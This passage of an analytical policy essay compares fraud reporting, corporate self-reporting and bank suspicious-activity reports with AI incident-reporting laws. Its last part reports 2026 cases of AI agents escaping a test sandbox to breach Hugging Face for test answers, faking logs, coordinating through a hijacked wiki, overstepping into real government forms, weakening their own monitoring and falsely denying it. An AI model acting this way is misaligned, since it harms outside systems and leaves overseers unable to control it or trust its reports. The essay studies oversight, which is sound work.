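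If refunds attract reports, more victims should have gone to their banks after the change, but the surveys show little sign that they did. The share of victims who said they had told their bank was 53 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2025. With about 500 victims in each survey, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance. The surveys also covered different periods, because the earlier one asked about frauds from the previous five years.

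A large effect was unlikely in any case. The share of lost money that victims got back rose only from 54 to 65 per cent, according to Frontier Economics. Only about a quarter of victims in the 2025 survey had heard of the new policy, so the survey does not show how people respond to a refund they know about.

Claims data are no clearer. In an early update, which the law firm A&O Shearman summarised, the Payment Systems Regulator found fewer claims than in a similar period of 2023. The number was rising each month, and the regulator expected it to keep rising as more victims heard of the policy. On the policy's first anniversary, the regulator took lower claim volumes as evidence that firms were stopping fraud. It therefore attributed a rise to better reporting and a fall to less fraud. Both explanations are plausible, but the number of claims alone cannot confirm either.

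Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy for the regulator, dated each scam by when the victim sent the money and counted only losses reported within six months. By this measure, average monthly losses in the policy's first year were 21 per cent lower than in April to December 2023. But when the same firms' losses are dated by claim, they rose by 20 per cent between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025.

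Slow reporting explains part of the contradiction, because some claims made in 2025 were about scams from before the policy, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Claims recorded by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, rose by 21 per cent over the same two years even excluding investment scams, which are among the slowest to come to light. The two comparisons also cover different months, and the number of scam payments began rising again in April 2025.

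Victims may also have become more willing to claim. Frontier Economics found no conclusive evidence on this, but if victims did become more willing, fraud fell by more than 21 per cent, because the data would include a larger share of the later scams.

The policy was a less clean experiment than the FTC's website because firms had months to prepare and victims' claims arrived after delays of days or years. A better test would compare customers of firms that had rarely paid refunds with customers of firms that usually had. If refunds encourage people to report, claims per victim should have risen more in the first group.

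### False claims and ordinary disputes

Refunds also give people a reason to lie. Firms rejected 0.2 per cent of claims, worth 0.5 per cent of the money claimed, because they concluded the customer had invented the fraud. They suspected more false claims than they could prove, and one firm told Frontier Economics that a customer's first false claim was very likely to succeed because of the tight deadlines. But firms can pause the deadline to investigate, and consumer groups argued that a firm that does not may have little basis for its suspicions.

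Across 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from an average of 1,500 a quarter before the policy to 2,600 after it, although their value grew only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms that had not followed the voluntary code. Many of their customers had a new reason to lie, but some of the increase could be because the firms also had a new reason to check claims more closely.

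Disagreements over what counted as fraud were more common than proven lies. For every 100 confirmed scams, firms rejected seven claims as ordinary disputes, such as complaints about unsatisfactory goods. Frontier Economics had no comparable figures from before the policy, so it could not tell whether refunds had led to more of these claims.

### Reporting harm from AI

People harmed by an AI system can report the harm to its developer, the organisation that used it, a regulator or an independent database. We don't know whether an easier form would bring in as many extra reports as it did at the FTC.

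An open channel alone does not seem to be enough to get people to report. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, but as of 2024 a few submitters had contributed most of its incidents. Companies may hold far more user reports in unpublished complaint files.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's new AI safety law, the RAISE Act, gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier, but their summary gives no figures on how users would respond. They also note that developers struggle to observe incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer's feedback button is little use if the person harmed is using somebody else's copy of the model, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone involved in supplying and deploying it.

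The fraud evidence suggests that victims will probably report first to the organisation that can fix their problem, and may tell no one else. The London patient with a false diabetes diagnosis needed his doctors to correct his record, much as a fraud victim needs a bank to return the money, and he had little to gain from telling a regulator.

A feedback button makes complaining almost effortless, but a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer could mean that the answer was dangerous, wrong or just too long. If AI users behave like visitors to the FTC's site, making reporting easier will also change which problems they report.

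AI companies could test this more cleanly than the FTC did by randomly assigning users to different forms on the same day and varying the form's length separately from any appeal to help others. They would also need to check a sample of the reports, because a form could draw more complaints about a chatbot's tone without uncovering more harm.

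## Firms that must report on themselves: evidence from financial fraud

A chemical plant, bank or AI developer that has caused harm often holds the best evidence of it. But a company that reports its own fault can expect a penalty, whereas a fraud victim who comes forward may hope for a refund. Laws that require firms to report can fail because firms stay silent, or because they send so many reports that nobody can pick out the important ones.

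### The price of owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how an authority can get people and firms to report their own harmful acts. Suppose the authority has a probability *p* of discovering a harm that a firm keeps quiet about, and would then impose a penalty *F*. If the penalty for a firm that reports is *R*, the firm does better to report when

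**R ≤ p × F**

For example, a chemical plant has leaked waste into a river. Inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of tracing the leak, and the penalty if they do is $10 million. Staying silent costs the plant $2 million on average, so it will report if the penalty for reporting is $2 million or less.

Setting that penalty at $2 million does not weaken deterrence, because a leak costs the plant the same on average whether or not the plant reports it. Self-reporting also saves inspectors work. If there are 1,000 leaks and inspectors trace one in five, they carry out 200 investigations. If plants report 600 of the leaks, inspectors can trace one in five of the other 400 with 80 investigations, and a plant that stays silent still faces a 20 per cent risk of being caught. Kaplow and Shavell add that firms benefit from swapping an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

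The scheme works much less well when discovery is unlikely.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence if the penalty is $10 million | Penalty for silence needed if reporting costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | $4 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $500,000 | $40 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $200 million |

A plant worth $30 million cannot pay $200 million. With a 1 per cent chance of discovery, even a penalty that took everything it owned would cost it only $300,000 on average. If reporting would bring $500,000 of lawsuits from people downstream, the plant will stay silent even if the authority imposes no penalty for reporting. A plant that expects to be forgiven whenever it reports also has less reason to maintain its pipes.

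The rule also affects which harms firms report. If a firm would pay $1 million for reporting a harm and $10 million if caught hiding it, it reports only when it puts the chance of discovery at 10 per cent or more. The authority therefore hears mostly about harms it had a fair chance of finding anyway. It also hears nothing from firms that never look for harm, such as a firm that doesn't check its pipes.

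### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

The chance of discovery is hard to measure because nobody has a list of undiscovered frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it by studying former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. It collapsed soon after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look hard for problems, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

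The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred any of it. The counts in this table are calculated from the study's totals and ratios.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio of the two rates |
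|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting enforcement by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The rate at which fraud comes to light is the rate at which companies commit it, multiplied by the share that is detected. If Arthur Andersen's former clients and other companies committed fraud equally often, dividing the other companies' rate of detected fraud by the former clients' rate cancels out how often fraud is committed. If extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the result is the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

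Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The estimate combines the auditors' cases with the corrected accounts, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not every kind of securities fraud. For instance, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's.

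The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which would make the estimate of 33 per cent too high. If it exposed only 80 per cent of frauds, the share that normally comes to light is 27 per cent. But the estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more fraudulent to begin with. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, the true share would be 50 per cent.

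To check this, Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998 to 2000 on eight measures and found no significant evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of the measures count misconduct that was eventually caught, so they could miss extra fraud that a lax auditor left hidden. The other four are more reassuring because they estimate the risk of manipulation from patterns in company accounts. Corrected accounts were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients (16.4 per cent compared with 13.7 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but if it was real, the 34 per cent estimate for corrected accounts should be about 40 per cent.

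The gap between the groups also largely disappeared in 2004 to 2006, which suggests that Andersen's clients were not permanently more prone to scandal. The evidence is weaker in another respect, because auditors exposed few frauds. If they had exposed five among former Andersen clients instead of seven, the ratio would be 0.41. The figures for corrected accounts are firmer, but a company can correct its accounts without having committed fraud. Even the securities cases are only allegations, because companies settled them out of court.

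The 2014 draft of Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one large company in seven was engaged in it. The 2023 version puts the figure at one in ten in an average year, dividing the 3.4 per cent of companies with known securities fraud by a detection rate of 0.33. Using the detection rate for securities fraud itself, 0.47, gives about 7 per cent.

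Even a one-in-three chance of discovery may not be enough to make a company confess to fraud. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a fraud costs a company 25 per cent of its share value if exposed, mainly through lost reputation, and about 11 per cent if it stays hidden. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the average loss is about 16 per cent. If confession did as much damage as exposure, silence would therefore be cheaper, even if the authority did not penalise companies that reported themselves. To make confession worthwhile, the authority would need to impose a large extra penalty on companies that stayed silent.

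### Who exposes corporate fraud

The chance of discovering fraud depends on other people as well as inspectors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not rely on investors, auditors or the SEC, the groups one might expect to find fraud. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or could earn a financial reward. The prospect of a better reputation seemed to be a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

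Rewarding employees who report fraud could therefore lead companies to report it too. If managers believe that a colleague may go to the authorities, *p* rises and reporting first becomes more attractive. However, the study covers only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew about other frauds and kept quiet.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of possible crime, has run a whistleblower programme since 2021. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* reports that the programme evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals that fiscal year. The bureau had only recently proposed its rules for paying rewards, so this count is weak evidence of how well rewards work.

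### When banks report too much

Banks' reports on their customers show the opposite failure, overreporting. A bank can be fined for missing a customer's crime, but it does not admit any wrongdoing of its own by reporting one.

American banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The rule is easy to enforce, but criminals can evade it by splitting a large deposit into several small ones. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which relies on the bank's judgement. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals would have no fixed threshold to stay under.

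Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how fines affect that judgement. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its checks flag 90 of those, along with 990 honest transfers. A flagged transfer has about an 8 per cent chance of being laundering, and an unflagged one about 0.1 per cent. If the bank reports only the flagged transfers, investigators know where to look, but if it reports all 10,000, each report has a 1 per cent chance of being about laundering, the same as a transfer chosen at random.

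Now suppose checking a transfer costs $10 and filing a report costs another $100. If the bank fails to report a case of laundering, the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of finding it and fining the bank. The table gives the bank's average cost per transfer.

| Fine for a missed case | Check nothing, report nothing | Check all, report only flagged transfers | Check all, report all |
|---|---|---|---|
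| $40,000 | $20 | $23 | $110 |
| $100,000 | $50 | $26 | $110 |
| $2 million | $1,000 | $121 | $110 |

With a $40,000 fine, the bank saves money by not checking. With a $100,000 fine, it checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones. With a $2 million fine, it reports every transfer, because the ten laundering cases among the unflagged ones are too great a risk. Takáts shows that prosecutions then fall back to the level they would be at with no reports, even though banks still pay to check and file.

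That extreme result depends on treating a report as a simple yes or no. Real SARs contain names, amounts and an account of what happened, so investigators can search and sort them. The easier this is, the less damage the extra reports cause.

### Evidence for and against crying wolf

The American data Takáts collected fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions increasingly saw filing as a way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

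These trends do not show that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the volume of laundering, which Takáts took to be stable, is only a rough estimate.

Italian data provide a better test. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used records of inspections and of the reports that banks filed before and after them. They compared changes over time across banks, which removes trends common to all of them. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

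dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about Italy. They studied 2009 to 2012, after the country had started asking banks to rely more on their own assessment of risk. False alarms probably increased, they found, while missed cases fell. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, whereas Gara and colleagues had data on the quality of the reports.

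The two findings can both be right, since more pressure on banks can produce both more useful reports and more false alarms. Takáts's model also predicts that fines help only up to a point, and Italy may not have passed that point.

### How many reports anyone uses

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN. That was up from 4.3 million in 2022 and fewer than 700,000 in 2004. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in 2025, though not all were for missed reports.

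Only 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, opened that year began with one of these filings. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, cites this as evidence that the reports are losing value. It attributes the 11.7 per cent to SARs, but FinCEN's figure covers every type of filing, and SARs alone started about 10.4 per cent.

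The usual defence of a report nobody needs today is that it may help a later investigation. Of the IRS cases opened in 2025, 88.6 per cent had at least one filing linked to the main subject. Investigators apparently open most cases for reasons other than these filings, then find the subject's name in them. If a report has a 1 per cent chance of proving useful each year, it has nearly a 10 per cent chance over ten years.

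However, the 88.6 per cent figure doesn't show how often a filing helped. Two-thirds of the cases had a main subject named in a currency transaction report, and an honest shopkeeper who regularly deposits cash can trigger many of these reports. To judge whether the link means much, we would need to know how often similar people who aren't under investigation also appear in the files.

The share of investigations that involve a report does not show what share of reports investigators use. Nearly every investigation could involve a report even if investigators never looked at most of them. In five FBI programmes, between 15 and 48 per cent of active investigations were linked to suspicious activity reports (SARs) or currency transaction reports. About 20,000 SARs, or 0.4 per cent of the year's total, named subjects in those programmes. That percentage is not an estimate of how many SARs are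 useful, because other agencies use them too and some of the remaining reports will matter later.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's online portal to look at about 5.4 per cent of the currency transaction reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The figure leaves out searches on some agencies' internal systems, and reports from 2023 had had little time to become useful. But it also covers reports up to ten years old, and most of those had still not been looked at through the portal. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent in each year since 2014.

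That percentage should not be applied to SARs, which contain a bank's reasons for suspicion. Official information on how SARs are used has been poor. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* reports GAO's finding that FinCEN lacked feedback from law enforcement. Without that feedback, banks also have little guidance on which reports were worth sending.

### Setting the penalties together

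Silence and crying wolf can both follow from the same comparison. If a firm thinks there is a probability *q* that an event is a genuine case, it will report when

**cost of reporting ≤ q × p × F**

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the firm knows what it has done, so *q* is 1 and the cost of reporting is the penalty *R*. A bank looking at a customer's transfer has to estimate *q*, and it will report every event for which *q* is at least the cost of reporting divided by *p × F*.

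Suppose examining a report costs the authority $2,000, and each genuine case it finds prevents $100,000 of harm. A report is worth examining if it has at least a 2 per cent chance of being genuine. Several combinations of costs and penalties would make firms use that standard, but changing just one cost or penalty in a combination would move them away from it.

| Firm's cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Penalty for silence | Lowest *q* at which the firm reports |
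|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | $500,000 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 1% | $500,000 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 20% | $500,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | 10% | $5 million | 0.2% |
| $10,000 | 10% | $5 million | 2% |

An authority therefore has to set the penalty for not reporting, the chance of discovery and the burden of a false alarm together. If it gets better at finding unreported cases, it may need to lower its fines, or firms will start reporting weaker suspicions. Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating harder. After September 2001, the United States instead raised both fines and investigative effort.

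Making reports easier to file can also backfire. The FTC's simpler form brought in more complaints, but those came from victims, who faced no fine for staying silent. In the bank example, if filing a report cost $1 instead of $100, no fine of any size would produce the right behaviour. With a fine below $22,000, the bank would skip its checks, and with a higher one it would report every transfer. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole so that banks would not be worse off on average.

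Such a fee makes less sense when firms report their own faults, because those reports are already expensive. A company that reports a possible fraud of its own risks lawsuits and a fall in its share price, whereas a bank that wrongly reports a customer may lose only a few hours of staff time. Heavy fines are therefore more likely to cause over-reporting of other people than of a firm's own faults.

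## Mandatory AI incident reporting: the laws and the 2026 record

Some AI developers must now report their failures, but only the most serious ones. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The European and American laws each set a *reporting threshold*, which is how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

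| Duty | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; less for deaths and infrastructure failures | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | No routine publication |
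| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement in 24-hour cases | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of such models | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | Yearly report by the office |
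| US federal process (begun October 2026) | AI developers | Not settled | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Not settled |

### Where the thresholds lie

The two European duties use the same definition of a serious incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, such an incident directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also accept fixed reporting deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach.

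California's statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. MultiState (2025) puts the line for a catastrophe at 50 or more people injured or $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
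4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the fourth can apply when nobody has been harmed. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

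The federal process has the lowest reporting threshold and the least legal force. In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it later put a defence official in charge of designing the procedure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the guidance that three federal agencies published the next day on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under this guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also asks for reports of near misses, but it is voluntary, and Fischer and Presta note that no federal statute clearly requires reports when an agent escapes its limits.

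Developers may follow federal standards instead of California's if the state designates the federal ones as equivalent or stricter, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025). Voluntary federal guidance probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no standard.

### A postponed duty and uneven fines

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July, as Cooley explains. That law delayed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

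Article 73's reporting duty will cover almost nothing until the postponed rules apply, because those rules, though in a different chapter, include the definition of a high-risk system. After that, if a lending model penalised certain postcodes, this could count as a serious incident because it might breach anti-discrimination laws. But the model's provider would have to notice the pattern first.

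The same amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Reports about those systems will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

The penalties differ far more than the definitions. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Suppose a developer with a turnover of $10 billion thinks an incident it doesn't report has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. At the maximum penalties, its expected fine for staying silent is $30 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. Under the self-reporting model,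 the Californian fine alone gives the company very little reason to report, since one lawsuit could easily cost more.

Both systems try to encourage reporting in other ways. The California Legislature protected employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, which makes discovery more likely. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make reporting less risky. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that principle will hold in practice.

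### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with the usual safety filters switched off, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

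For those five days, the case had not passed the attribution filter. Hugging Face had detected, recorded and reported the harm, but the police had a computer crime with no known culprit. Hugging Face's security staff could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions. A small business with the same intruder might have reported an ordinary hack or noticed nothing.

Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. OpenAI (2026) writes that its security team found the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two teams made contact. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. OpenAI may well have noticed the activity without knowing that its models had reached Hugging Face.

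OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study what the models had done. About 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they found, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. However, the investigators could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

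### Whether any law required a report

At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply.

The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, which is narrower than KQED's statement that it expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so agents that fake their own logs are at least candidates for the fourth kind of incident. The official's conclusion is still defensible, because the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it did.

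In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state considered the hack serious enough for a lawsuit even though it fell below the state's threshold for a report. Other developers may conclude that disclosing incidents puts them at risk of being sued. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, since the victim had already gone public and called the police.

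OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it involved no death, infrastructure failure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

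Another dispute concerns the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype it had never meant to release. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, points out that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

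The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The legal duty gave the regulator a way to ask for more, even though nobody had settled whether the duty applied.

### The cases that followed

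Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and these didn't trigger California's law either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). More cases came out through the autumn.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who found it | Who learned of it, and when | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face; OpenAI says its own team also saw activity | Police and public by 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | California: no. EU: disputed |
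| Anthropic model enters three outside organisations | Summer | Disclosed by Anthropic | Public, soon after the OpenAI case | California: no. EU: disputed |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Public in early September; EU had a report by 7 September | EU: doubtful |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May | Outside researchers | Public in September; no formal EU report by 18 September | EU: unclear |
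| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI | Australian government in September | None clearly |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies in an outside lab's test | Not stated | Not stated | Public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked | None clearly |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Disclosed by Anthropic | US government and public by October | None clearly |
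| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Philadelphia police in early October | None clearly |

The German case shows how little an outsider can learn from a legal report. For two months, agents had used a dormant wiki to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Researchers made this public on 4 September. Three days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the law's only deadline is "without undue delay", so the date is needed to judge whether OpenAI complied. Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before they spoke publicly.

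OpenAI may not have had to file that report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any part of the legal definition. Yet OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, where researchers alleged that its agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, an allegation OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats that as a failure to comply, but concedes that the law is unclear on how severe an incident has to be. Euractiv also says that OpenAI did not report the German case, but the Commission's spokesman had already confirmed on the record that it did.

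In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

The visa applications did less damage. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the submissions to the government. This looks like a control incident under the new federal guidance, but it falls far below the thresholds in California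 and the EU.

OpenAI has also begun publishing cases as a series. In mid-September it announced an internal framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

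That denial is closer to California's fourth kind of incident than most of the others are. California keeps individual reports confidential, so it is not public whether OpenAI reported it to the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. None became public through a legally required report. A confidential report would not have told the public anything, so this is weaker evidence against the laws than it may seem. But officials' statements show that the Hugging Face breach, the largest known case, did not have to be reported, at least in California.

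### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't address slow discovery. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took roughly two months to notice the model's false tip, then told the police within a couple of weeks. Cutting California's 15-day limit to New York's 72 hours could at most have shortened the second delay.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month, so either deadline would have brought the news forward by weeks if the law had applied. A shorter deadline helps when a company knows about an incident and delays reporting it, but catching incidents the company has not noticed takes better monitoring, or victims who can recognise what has happened and know whom to call.

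A developer with only preliminary findings may not yet know whether an incident is serious enough to meet the reporting threshold. If it waits until it is sure, as OpenAI did in Australia, it will miss the deadline in the cases that are hardest to assess.

### Searching old records

A *look-back* is a search of old records for incidents that a company missed or did not report at the time. Several developers appear to have carried one out after July. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. By 28 July, OpenAI's review had found that its models had got into a handful of accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said then that it had seen nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach.

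This resembles the collapse of Arthur Andersen, when a sudden rise in scrutiny exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Scrutiny increased in July, but most of OpenAI's 19 published cases date from May or June, before the breach became public, so the publicity cannot have caused them.

But the Andersen study had a comparison group, which would be hard to find among AI developers. There are only a few leading developers, they run agents on very different scales, and probably all of them searched harder after July. If one developer found ten cases and another found two, the first might have more accidents, run five times as many agents, or have searched better.

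A comparison within one developer would avoid much of this. Take a fixed period before the breach, and let *a* be the number of incidents the developer already knew about, *b* the number of additional ones the look-back found, and *s* the share of hidden incidents that the look-back was able to find. Then

**share already known = a ÷ (a + b ÷ s)**

Suppose a developer knew of 4 incidents and its look-back found 16 more.

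| Share of hidden incidents the look-back finds (*s*) | Estimated total | Share already known | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 36 | 11% | 16 |
| 25% | 68 | 6% | 48 |

Nobody outside the companies knows any of the three numbers. OpenAI's list does not separate what the company knew in June from what it found in August, and a published list may leave out cases the company judged too minor. The estimate also needs one definition of an incident for the whole period. If the company started counting odd behaviour in August that it would have ignored in June, *b* would rise without any improvement in the search.

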